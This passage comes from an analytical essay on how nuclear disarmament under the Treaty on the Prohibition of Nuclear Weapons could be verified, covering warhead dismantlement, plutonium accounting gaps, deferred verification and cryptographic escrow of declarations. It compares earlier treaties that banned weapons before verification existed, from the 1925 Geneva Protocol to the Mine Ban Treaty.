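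The critics can reply that the parties have had almost six years. In 2017 Ford found no list of the open questions and no date for settling them. The York project has since supplied a reasonable list, but the parties still have no timetable, and a government thinking of joining could not find out what inspections it would have to accept.

Designation is the main test in both readings, but the parties could do a great deal without it. They could adopt a definition of "irreversible", agree on a minimum right to inspect undeclared sites or publish a model elimination plan. None of these would require inspectors, and the research for most of them already exists. It would also be better to agree on them before a nuclear-armed state joins and can take part in the decisions.

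Designating a body need not be expensive either. The parties could decide now which body would take on the role if a state announced that it wanted to join, and pay for it only then. They would need that body's consent, which could be difficult to get from the IAEA, given the doubts about its mandate that Giorgou described. But it would be better to find this out now than after a nuclear-armed state has ratified.

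The parties were right not to build an inspectorate, but they have been slow to turn their research into rules. Critics are still right that the treaty lacks a clear verification mechanism, though the parties have not ignored the problem. They have paid for studies and set up a standing source of scientific advice. The criticism will be weaker if the decisions of December 2026 include agreed definitions or inspection principles. If the parties only renew the working group, they will still be preparing to decide after four meetings.

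## Whether elimination could be verified when a state joins

If a nuclear-armed state ratified the treaty, inspectors would have to confirm that it had destroyed the warheads it declared, that it had declared all of them, and that it could not quickly build more. Thomas Shea, a specialist in IAEA verification, gave a similar list in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute (2020): eliminate the arsenal, eliminate or convert the facilities, and never produce nuclear weapons again.

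Checking that the declaration is complete is by far the hardest task. Inspectors can measure the warheads a state presents, but they have to find any it leaves out, or show from records and measurements that the state had no material left to make more.

### Destroying the declared warheads

Kütt and Mian describe how a weapons plant usually takes a warhead apart. Workers identify it by the gamma rays and neutrons it gives off, and X-ray it to check that it is safe to handle. They disable the firing mechanism, remove the electronics and the container of tritium (a gas that boosts the explosion), and separate the plutonium and uranium parts. States commonly store those parts, which could go into another warhead. Kütt and Mian therefore borrow a stricter test from Theodore Taylor, a former American weapon designer, who counted a warhead as destroyed only if its major components would have to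 be remade before reuse.

Inspectors have to be sure that an object is a real warhead, but the state will not let them learn its design. Engineers have developed two methods for this. An "information barrier" takes a measurement and shows the inspector only a yes or no, for example whether the object contains more than an agreed amount of plutonium. The template method compares the object with another that everyone accepts as a genuine warhead. In Field Test 34, an American exercise in the 1960s, inspectors were more likely to confirm that weapons were authentic when they used instruments as well as visual inspection.

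The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification has studied this problem most closely. The United States launched it in 2015, and it involved 25 countries in its early years. In 2017 it concluded that several countries together could monitor the dismantlement of a warhead, a finding that NTI's *New Interactive Graphic Illustrates A Verifiable Path to Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* repeats. France and Germany tested the procedures in 2019 and 2022 at Jülich, a German research centre, where inspectors followed a mock warhead through dismantlement. In March 2023 UNIDIR ran an exercise at a former air-defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland to practise confirming that a military base had no nuclear weapons.

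But NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* points out that no group of countries has ever verified the dismantlement of a real warhead. A mock-up cannot show whether security officers at a weapons plant would allow a foreign instrument next to a real warhead, and getting their permission may well be the hardest part. Still, verifying dismantlement looks achievable. The state knows where its declared warheads are and has agreed to give them up, so the remaining problems are mostly about secrecy.

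### What an accounting error could hide

To check that a declaration is complete, inspectors work out how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium the state ever made or acquired, then subtract what it used in tests and reactors, lost in waste or sent abroad. The result should match the amount they can weigh today, but in a large programme the two never match exactly.

The United States, for example, publishes its plutonium accounts. UNIDIR's *Deferred Verification* (2017), by Pavel Podvig and Joseph Rodgers, reports that the latest American account listed a measured stock of 95.4 tonnes, 2.4 tonnes less than the records implied. The gap is about 2.5% of the stock.

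The IAEA assumes that a state needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A common estimate for a modern warhead is about 4 kilograms. The table converts accounting errors of different sizes into numbers of bombs, but only roughly, because some of the American plutonium is not weapon-grade.

| Error in a stock of 95.4 tonnes | Plutonium in doubt | Bombs at 8 kg each | Warheads at 4 kg each |
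|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 kg | 12 | 24 |
| 1% | 954 kg | 119 | 239 |
| 2.5% (the actual gap) | 2,400 kg | 300 | 600 |
| 5% | 4,770 kg | 596 | 1,193 |

If each warhead needs 4 kilograms of plutonium, the amount missing from the American accounts would be enough for as many warheads as China had at the start of 2025. To rule out ten hidden warheads, the accounts would have to be accurate to within 40 kilograms, or about 0.04%. That is 60 times more accurate than the United States has managed with full access to its own sites and files.

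A government that wanted to keep 100 kilograms of plutonium could hide it in a gap of this size, and inspectors would have no reason to suspect it from the accounts alone. The gap is not itself evidence that anyone has done so. In an earlier American account, 68% of the difference dated from before the late 1960s, when record-keeping was worse. Plutonium also ends up in waste, where it is hard to measure. Errors can go the other way too, as when Britain found 0.22 tonnes more highly enriched uranium than its records showed.

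A dishonest government could also falsify its production records to leave out the material it had hidden, so that the records matched its declared stock. Inspectors would then need evidence from outside the records, which methods called *nuclear archaeology* are designed to provide. For example, trace elements in a reactor's graphite change as the reactor runs, so a sample can show roughly how much plutonium the reactor made. Patton, Philippe and Mian (2019), in *Fit for Purpose*, expect such methods to be essential for any state with a larger or older programme than South Africa's. These methods reduce the uncertainty about how much material a state produced, but reducing it to ten warheads' worth would take extraordinary precision.

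### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa's secret disarmament is the closest thing to a test of the treaty's "destroy and join" route. The country produced about 990 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, of which about 480 kilograms went to the weapons programme. By the time it joined the NPT and accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1991, it had already destroyed its bombs, so inspectors could not see them. The government at first declared its nuclear material without disclosing that it had ever had bombs.

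After the government admitted the programme, the IAEA had to reconstruct it from the remaining uranium, the buildings, the people and the paperwork. The government had destroyed the technical documents on the weapons, but it gave the inspectors its production records and let them into the facilities. In 1993 the inspectors found that the declared amount of uranium was consistent with the records. This did not prove that the declaration was complete, because the records could have been wrong.

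The agency kept analysing past production for years, and widened its work once South Africa's Additional Protocol took effect. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, described the investigation as a "dynamic process of dialogue" in which the two sides gradually worked out what further assurance the agency needed. Podvig and Rodgers write that some questions about the weapons programme may still be open, although the agency reached its final conclusion in 2010.

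If South Africa's accounts had the same 2.5% error as the American ones, inspectors could have missed about 25 kilograms of enriched uranium, roughly the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. Other countries could accept that uncertainty, particularly because South Africa had cooperated and had no nuclear-armed rival nearby. The same percentage error in the American stock leaves enough material for hundreds of warheads in doubt.

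Canada's case shows how much work even a minor military connection can create. Canada never built a bomb, but it separated about 17 kilograms of plutonium between 1949 and 1954, and later made about 250 kilograms for the United States in spent reactor fuel. After its Additional Protocol took effect in 2000, Canada gave the IAEA more than 300,000 pages of documents on this work. Even with the government trying to help, the agency took until 2005 to reach its conclusion.

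### Podvig's "deferred verification"

Podvig and Rodgers think inspectors could verify elimination without seeing any warheads. They reason that a state knows the weight of plutonium in its warheads very accurately, probably to the gram, because each one contains a documented amount. The large errors come from old production lines, chemical solutions and waste.

They would therefore divide a country's nuclear complex in two. Warheads, their components and any other secret material would go into a "closed segment" that inspectors could not enter. The state would declare the total weight of material in it. Everything else, including every plant capable of producing plutonium or enriched uranium, would be in an "open segment" that inspectors could examine. The state could never add material to the closed segment. Before removing material, the state would convert it to a form that revealed no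 secrets, and inspectors would then weigh it. Once the closed segment was empty, inspectors could enter to check that nothing was left.

The United States, for example, has reported 67.7 tonnes of plutonium in its military's warheads and in the weapons and components stored at its Pantex plant. If it declared that amount and only 67.2 tonnes were recovered, it would have to explain the missing half tonne. Dismantling dummy weapons would not help it, because the total would still fall short. An information barrier could not be used for this accounting, since it shows only that an object contains more than a certain amount of plutonium.

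Article 4 of the treaty leaves the parties to decide later who will verify disarmament and how. Podvig and Rodgers's proposal, called "deferred verification", would settle the method and have the state commit to a number at the beginning, deferring only the weighing. They designed it for a proposed treaty to end the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, under which states could keep their arsenals for some time. At a 2019 seminar in Vienna, summarised in VCDNP's *Deferred Verification* (2019), Podvig said it could also help to disarm North Korea.

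In the journal version of their proposal, Podvig and Rodgers suggest adapting it to the TPNW by limiting the closed segment to a few guarded sites under safeguards, where the state would dismantle its own warheads. Podvig developed this approach for "join and destroy" in a 2021 article. According to his summary in *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025), the state would initially reveal only the total amount of material inside the closed segment. The working group's co-chairs described a very similar model in 2025.

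This scheme is the most practical available because it relies on weighing and bookkeeping, which the IAEA already does well. But, like the co-chairs' model, it depends on the declaration being complete. In an article also called *Deferred Verification*, Tamara Patton and Alexander Glaser examined how a state might keep more than it declared. They suggest using nuclear archaeology to reduce the uncertainty in the open segment, where inspectors would have to look for signs of a hidden stock.

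### Sealing the records now

A state could make its declaration harder to falsify by committing to it years before anyone reads it. Glaser and Philippe proposed this for lists of warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017). Philippe, Glaser and Felten extended the idea to a whole weapons programme, with North Korea as their example, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019).

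The method uses a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any document into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but in practice nobody can work backwards from the string to the document or find a second document that produces it. A government could therefore publish the string and keep the document secret. When it disclosed the document years later, anyone could use the string to check that the text was unchanged.

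A single string for the whole declaration would force the government to reveal everything at once. Philippe and colleagues avoid this by laying a grid of 151,200 points over North Korea, slightly more than a mile apart from north to south. Each point has its own sealed entry, even if nothing is there. Their method combines the strings for neighbouring entries in pairs, then pairs the results again, until a single string remains after 18 rounds. North Korea would hand over only that final string. To reveal one site, it would show the entry for that point and the 18 other strings needed to recalculate the final one. It could thus reveal the 100 to 200 real sites one at a time, without giving the United States a list of targets at the start of the talks.

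This also helps to check whether the declaration is complete. If American intelligence suspected that weapons were stored in a particular valley, the United States could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether it had listed a site there. If it had, inspectors could wait to visit it. If it had not, they would need to inspect the valley, and finding a weapons store would show that the declaration was false.

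A government could still seal a false record, but it would have to do so before it knew what a defector or a satellite picture would reveal. It could also seal new records every year, each linked to the last, so that it could not alter earlier records without detection. This would partly solve the problem that inspectors who arrive in 2035 cannot see what happened in 2025. Any nuclear-armed state could start sealing records now without joining the treaty.

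The secrets would have to stay safe for decades, though. When Philippe and colleagues wrote, nobody had publicly reversed any of the hash functions that the US standards agency recommends, but researchers had broken an older one, SHA-1, by producing two documents with the same string. A government could reseal its records with a stronger function to prove that it had not swapped them, but it could not take back a string it had already published, so the old function would still have to protect its secrets.

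Patton and Podvig (2025) combined sealed declarations with satellite imagery in a report for UNIDIR. In one of their examples, a state promises to limit the number of missiles in its silos. From time to time, a public random number generator picks some of the silos that the state has declared empty, and the state opens them for commercial satellites to photograph. A state joining the TPNW could use something similar to show that it had taken its missiles off operational status. The treaty does not assign anyone to check this. The method would work less well for mobile missiles, and not at all for bombs in a bunker.

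### Who would do the work

Shea's 2018 book proposes a large standing organisation to control disarmament, an idea with a long history that includes American and Soviet government proposals from the 1960s. Such a body would have trained staff and procedures ready when a state applied. Shea would have it concentrate on "mission-critical" spaces and leave out places such as administrative offices, although Article 4 covers all facilities related to nuclear weapons. The main drawback is that it would be expensive. For comparison, in 2019 the chemical weapons inspectorate cost about $75 million a year and the IAEA's regular budget was about $400 million.

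Patton and colleagues propose that the authority grow as the parties need it. It would begin with a scientific advisory board, which the parties have since created, and a support unit of a few people. Such units cost other treaties about $200,000 to $500,000 a year. When a nuclear-armed state decided to join, the parties would turn the board and unit into an organisation that negotiated the plan and recruited inspectors. After the state had disarmed, the organisation would shrink, keeping enough staff to preserve its knowledge and prepare for the next case.

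They drew their lessons from the two UN commissions that inspected Iraq. UNSCOM, set up in 1991, borrowed most of its experts from governments, and the United States used it as cover to intercept Iraqi communications. The scandal helped discredit the commission, which never returned to Iraq. Its successor, UNMOVIC, employed its own core staff and trained a reserve of outside inspectors. The reserve grew from 23 people after the first course in 2000 to 380 from 55 countries in 2003.

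Three years is quick for an organisation of that kind, but Article 4 gives a state that joins while armed only 60 days to submit its plan. The parties would do well to start training a reserve before anyone applies, as Patton and colleagues also suggest. *Dual-Track Nuclear Disarmament* (Herzog 2026) defends the treaty's design as a combination of stigma and institutions built up over time. That is a fair account of the strategy, but the institutions have to be ready by the time stigma persuades an armed state to join.

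The IAEA would have to handle the safeguards in any case, and its statute probably allows it to do more. However, it has little experience of military sites, and it passes sensitive weapons information only to inspectors from the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. If Pakistan joined the TPNW first, the treaty would depend on American, Russian, Chinese, British and French inspectors for its most delicate work, although all five governments reject it. The five also strongly influence the agency's decisions. Patton and colleagues would therefore have the new organisation supervise the plan while the IAEA accounted for the plutonium and uranium. Podvig's scheme would fit this division of work well.

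### Preventing a quick restart

Inspectors can more easily confirm that a state has closed its reactors and enrichment plants than find a few kilograms of plutonium, because the plants are large and a demolished one would take years to replace. Past arms control treaties also provide some experience. VCDNP's *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (2025) notes that American agreements with the Soviet Union and Russia set out how to dismantle weapons systems so that nobody could use them for their original purpose.

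After that, the IAEA would have to keep monitoring the state under a full Additional Protocol, which goes further than the versions the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept today. Patton and colleagues also propose that the authority track new technology, since a cheaper way of enriching uranium could make a programme easier to restart than when the authority certified its end.

All of this depends on the declaration being complete. A government with 40 kilograms of hidden plutonium could make ten warheads without a reactor, using a workshop and some of its former weapons staff. It could have them ready long before inspectors noticed activity at any of the old sites.

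### From six bombs to thousands

Dismantlement can be scaled up. Kütt and Mian estimate that the nuclear-armed states built more than 125,000 warheads by 2013 and took apart over 100,000 of them, an average of more than 1,400 a year. Most of these states have only one or a few suitable plants, which could cause delays, though disarmament would free those plants from other work. Weighing the material removed from 5,000 warheads is much the same job as for 50, but takes longer. Cryptographic records scale best, since sealing a million entries takes little more work than sealing a thousand.

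Searching for undeclared material does not scale in this way. A bigger programme has more sites and older records, and the same percentage error in accounting for its material amounts to more bombs. It also needs more inspectors for longer. Iran never finished a weapon, yet American auditors found that monitoring its 2015 nuclear deal would cost the IAEA an extra $10 million a year for 15 years. Doubt would be greatest about Russia and the United States, which hold about 86% of the world's plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

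Podvig and Rodgers expect that checking the declarations of the largest programmes could take decades. The United States could therefore meet the treaty's ten-year deadline for its declared warheads years before inspectors reached a conclusion about hidden ones. The parties should decide in advance what the authority may certify then. It could truthfully report that the state had destroyed everything it declared and that inspectors had found no sign of anything else, but not that the state had no warheads left.

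Podvig and Rodgers believe that a competent agency with enough time and full cooperation could establish "with some confidence" that a state had nothing hidden, and that other countries would eventually have to accept this finding despite its limits. That seems reasonable for a small programme such as North Korea's, if the government really cooperated. For the United States or Russia, a rival would have to accept an uncertainty as large as some countries' entire arsenals. "Active reassurance" would make a clean result easier to believe without making the plutonium accounts more accurate.

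The negotiators could not have removed this doubt by writing a longer treaty in 2017, because it comes from decades of poor records and unmeasured waste. Waiting can still make it worse, as states dismantle old reactors, the people who ran them die, and records go missing. A state that may want others to believe its declaration in 2040 therefore has good reason to measure its waste and seal its records now.

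## What happened when other treaties banned first

Supporters and critics of the TPNW both appeal to precedent. Supporters can cite poison gas, which states banned in 1925 without inspections and placed under a strong inspectorate in the 1990s. Critics can cite biological weapons, where the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme under a ban that had no verification.

| Treaty | Verification in the text | Date for it | Had the states with the weapon joined? | What followed |
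|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | None | None | Most major powers by 1930; Japan and the United States only in the 1970s | Gas attacks by some members; a full ban with inspectors after 68 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Complaints to the Security Council | None | Yes | A secret Soviet programme and still no inspectorate |
| Article IX of the same convention, on chemical weapons | A duty to negotiate "effective measures" | None | Yes | The Chemical Weapons Convention after 21 years |
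| NPT safeguards, 1968 | IAEA inspections, with details to follow | 180 days to start talks, then 18 months | They cover states without the weapon | A model agreement about a year after entry into force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | A complete system with its own inspectorate | From entry into force | Yes, the two largest owners in 1997 | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023 |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Annual reports and optional fact-finding missions | First report within 180 days | Many, but not the United States, Russia or China | Tens of millions of mines destroyed; five members left |
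| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | A global sensor network and inspections | Ready by entry into force | Partly | A working network, but the treaty is not in force |

### Chemical weapons

The delegates who banned gas warfare had gone to Geneva in May 1925 to regulate the arms trade. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes how the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that the ban would leave them unable to match a neighbour that could make its own. There was also no good way to distinguish chemicals meant for war from those meant for factories. A military committee recommended leaving the question to a special conference.

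Switzerland wanted to go further at once, and the American delegate suggested reusing the wording of a 1922 treaty that had never entered into force. Twelve days later, on 17 June, the delegates signed the Geneva Protocol. According to Zanders, they did not want to defer the ban to an unspecified future conference. The TPNW's supporters made much the same argument in 2017.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol, reprinted in NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, is about a page long. It does not provide for verification or promise any. It bans the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their production or storage, and it binds members only in their dealings with one another. Many members also reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In 1938 the Soviet marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that his country was "fully prepared" to answer chemical and biological attacks with the same weapons (Zilinskas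 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*).

Members broke even this limited ban. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. But the European powers did not use gas against each other's armies in the Second World War, despite having large stocks of it. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) calls the treaty at best a "qualified success", because deterrence and the practical difficulty of using such weapons may also explain the restraint.

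A wartime statement by President Roosevelt shows how hard it is to separate the norm against gas from the threat of retaliation as causes of restraint. Roosevelt said that gas had been "outlawed by the general opinion of civilized mankind", words close to the Protocol's own, although the United States did not ratify it until 1975. He also said that the United States would use such weapons only if its enemies used them first.

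In Article IX of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, members promised to negotiate in good faith towards "early agreement" on a stronger ban on chemical weapons. They set no deadline, but their first review conference had to examine progress.

For most of the next 15 years, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over inspections. The Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections at short notice in 1987. In 1991 the United States gave up its plan to keep a small stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. Iraq's attacks had meanwhile made the subject urgent. NTI's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* records that governments met in Paris in January 1989 and reaffirmed the 1925 ban. From 1987, the Protocol also gave the UN a legal basis for investigating alleged attacks, a limited form of verification that came 62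 years after the ban.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. Members must declare their stocks and production plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that members destroy them. The inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants, and any member can request a short-notice challenge inspection of another. Leiden Law Blog's *The future of verification* attributes members' trust in the organisation to its independent inspectorate, and contrasts this with the TPNW's unnamed authority.

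Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had ten years to destroy their weapons, with up to five more on request, the same limits the TPNW's parties chose in Vienna. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. By then states had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents under inspection. The convention has not stopped all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after that.

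The 1925 ban on using chemical weapons is the best precedent for banning first, but it is weaker than it looks. It gave later negotiators an accepted rule to build on, but inspections began only after the two countries with the largest stockpiles had decided they could do without the weapons.

### Biological weapons

States took up biological weapons separately because they expected them to be easier to ban than chemical weapons. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons alone in 1969, while the Soviet Union wanted to include chemical weapons. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a short history of the talks, Washington sided with Britain because biological weapons presented "less intractable problems". Many countries kept chemical weapons to deter attacks and would hesitate to give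 them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. President Nixon renounced biological weapons that November without waiting for other countries to do so.

The Soviet Union changed its position in March 1971, and by August it had agreed with the United States on a text for the Biological Weapons Convention. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, an op-ed from the Virtual Biosecurity Center, they dropped the on-site verification in Britain's draft. The convention required members to destroy their stocks within nine months but assigned no one to check that they had. A member that suspected another could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The General Assembly commended the text by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it considered the international controls inadequate, and China called the convention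 a "sham".

The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositaries (the governments that keep its records), had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. Zilinskas writes that around 1972 its leaders decided to start a second, larger programme that would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of them disguised as civilian research or drug production. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

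Foreign governments learned the full size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only from senior scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, though high-level Russian officials have since denied this.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was far older than the treaty that banned such weapons, so the lack of inspections did not cause it, but it did make cheating much safer. The ban may also have made other governments less watchful. Davis (1999) argues in *Nuclear blindness* that after 1972 Western countries closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and lost their specialists. Even after the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous". Supporters of an unverified ban seldom consider that a government that trusts the ban may stop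 looking for violations.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been trying to add verification since the 1980s. They agreed on voluntary data exchanges in 1986 and asked experts to study possible checks in 1991. In 1995 a group open to all members began negotiating a binding protocol that would provide for declarations, laboratory visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would expose American biological defences and companies' secrets without catching cheats. Because the group worked by consensus, the rejection ended the talks.

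Members did not return to the subject until 2022, when they set up a new working group on strengthening the convention. Its mandate covers compliance and verification, including "possible legally-binding measures". The main verification proposal in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) is another working group, which would report to the review conference after next. That conference is due in 2032, 60 years after the convention opened for signature. The draft also proposes increasing the convention's support staff from four to seven.

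Even this modest outcome is uncertain. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text. But Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States had questioned the words "legally-binding". According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), controls on the transfer of biological materials and equipment were among the most disputed subjects. The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

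Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and CBW Events gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. This is evidence that the prohibition helped, but it does not show that verification will follow a ban.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT's negotiators also left the details of inspection until after signature, but they settled much more than the TPNW's negotiators did. Article III named the IAEA as the inspector, defined its task and set deadlines. The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970, so its first members had to open talks with the agency by 1 September and have an agreement in force within 18 months of starting those talks.

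The IAEA had existed since 1957 and was already inspecting some reactors. In 1970 its governing board set up a committee to write the new rules, and by spring 1971 the committee had produced INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. Finland brought the first such agreement into force in February 1972.

The NPT deferred verification, and several countries with large nuclear industries did not ratify it until they knew what verification would involve. West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands signed in the late 1960s but ratified only in 1975, after agreeing with the IAEA on how its inspectors would work alongside Euratom, the European Community's own nuclear inspectorate. Japan ratified in 1976. Ford wanted any nuclear-armed state thinking of joining the TPNW to know what its verification would involve, too.

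The NPT set a deadline for safeguards agreements, but not every state met it. North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 and brought its agreement into force in April 1992, almost five years late. Inspectors soon found that its plutonium declaration did not match their measurements. The original safeguards also focused on material that states had declared, a weakness exposed in 1991 when inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear program. Still, nearly every state without nuclear weapons now has a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

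The NPT contains a second deferred promise, in Article VI, where its members undertake to negotiate on disarmament. The article names no agency and sets no date, and after 56 years it has produced no inspectorate. The named agency and deadline in Article III may account for the difference, but the careful wording of Article III and the vague wording of Article VI may also simply reflect what the United States and the Soviet Union wanted. They led the drafting, and they wanted other countries inspected but were in no hurry to disarm themselves.

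The TPNW's negotiators copied the NPT's 180-day and 18-month deadlines into their own safeguards articles, but they set no similar deadline for the competent international authority.

### The Mine Ban Treaty

The campaign for the TPNW borrowed much of its strategy from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Campaigners and middle-sized governments wrote that treaty quickly, outside the usual UN forum, and accepted that the United States, Russia and China would not join. They hoped stigma would affect those countries anyway.

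Verification under the Mine Ban Treaty is light. Members report every year on their stocks and minefields. If one member suspects another of cheating, a majority can send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts, but they have never done so. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, with extensions available for clearance. They have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Members could tolerate weak checks because an undeclared box of mines matters far less than an undeclared warhead.

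The Mine Ban Treaty also seems to have influenced states that did not join. Legal exports of anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and most of the countries that once made them no longer do. The United States has barely used them since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 it limited their future use to the Korean Peninsula. Some of this restraint began before the treaty, since Congress had banned exports in 1992. It has also weakened in wartime. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2024.

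In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa landmine treaty because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus (Liang, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, 2025). The three Baltic states gave notice in June and were out by the end of December. Finland left on 10 January 2026, six months after giving notice (Ukrinform, *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty*, 2026), and Poland was due to leave soon afterwards. No humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Lithuania and Finland also plan to make mines again (Reuters, *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty*, 2025).

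These five countries were worried about Russia, which had never joined the treaty, rather than cheating by other members, so better inspections would not have kept them in. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) argues that the withdrawals were meant more to show determination than to gain a useful weapon. If so, the precedent is worse for the TPNW, because a frightened government would have a much stronger reason to want nuclear weapons back.

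The Mine Ban Treaty does not let a country leave while it is at war, so in July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the text does not provide for. Article 17 of the TPNW restricts withdrawal in a similar way. A member under attack might respond as Ukraine did, so the clause offers less protection than its wording suggests.

### The test ban's monitoring network

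The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a working verification network, but its ban on all nuclear test explosions has never taken effect. States signed the treaty in 1996 and set up a commission to build the network without waiting for the treaty to take effect. The treaty specifies 337 stations and laboratories to detect shock waves in the ground, oceans and atmosphere and radioactive particles in the air. About 300 of them now work, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

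The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specific states have ratified it. Nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents argued that nobody could verify it. The treaty's monitoring network has improved greatly since then, but the Senate has not voted again. This is fairly strong evidence that better verification does not by itself persuade a reluctant government to accept a ban.

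The network is still useful because a government considering a secret test must expect other countries to detect all but the smallest explosions. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor found that no state carried out an explosive test in 2025, though it reported a continuing risk in China, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the test-ban treaty enters into force.

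The TPNW's parties could likewise build part of their verification system before any nuclear-armed state joins, but the test ban had two advantages. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states had signed it and agreed to host stations, and sensors can detect an explosion from outside a country's borders, whereas hidden plutonium gives no such signal.

### Why verification followed in some cases

A treaty's wording only partly explains whether verification follows. The Geneva Protocol promised no verification, yet chemical weapons eventually got an inspectorate. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1994 to negotiate binding measures and still have none. Setting a date and naming an agency helped the NPT because the agency already had staff and had done similar work. The deadline would have been easier to miss if the agency had not yet existed.

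The attitude of the most powerful weapon owners toward inspections mattered more. Both superpowers belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, so their membership alone was not enough to secure inspections. Nuclear safeguards came quickly because Washington and Moscow wanted other countries inspected. Chemical inspections came once each was ready to give up its own stocks and wanted proof that the other had done so. The biological protocol failed when the United States decided that the harm inspections would do to it outweighed the value of what they would reveal.

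How easily a ban could be verified also depended on what it covered. Chemical arsenals consist of thousands of tonnes of material in guarded depots, and reactors are hard to hide. But a biological weapon can start with a tiny culture and equipment that also makes vaccines. Nuclear disarmament resembles both cases, because inspectors could track declared warheads but might miss a few kilograms of plutonium.

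In 1969, the United States was willing to accept an unverified ban on weapons it had already decided to abandon, but it wanted reliable assurance before giving up those it still valued. Nuclear-armed states value their warheads more than any other weapon, so they are likely to insist on knowing in advance how a ban would be verified. That supports Ford's objection, even though verification is not these states' main reason for rejecting the TPNW now.

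A handful of treaties cannot establish a general rule. The chemical and biological weapons conventions both grew out of the Geneva Protocol, so they are not independent cases. The Chemical Weapons Convention also owed much to the end of the Cold War, which was outside the drafters' control. Nobody knows how often states would have used gas without the 1925 ban. The list also omits bans that were never concluded because states could not agree on verification, and those failures would count in favour of banning first.

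The TPNW most resembles the Mine Ban Treaty. States without the largest arsenals wrote both treaties, went ahead without the major military powers and relied on stigma to change those powers' behaviour. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor compares the growth of the TPNW's membership with that of the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention, but neither of those treaties could enter into force until the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had ratified it.

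The Mine Ban Treaty is only partly encouraging for the TPNW's supporters. It produced results from the beginning, without waiting for the great powers, because many of its members had mines to destroy, whereas the TPNW's members have no warheads. The TPNW's promise to designate an authority later is closer to Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention, an undated promise to negotiate a ban on chemical weapons. The owners of chemical weapons had signed that promise themselves, and they still took 21 years to keep it.

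## Two views on banning frontier AI before verification is ready

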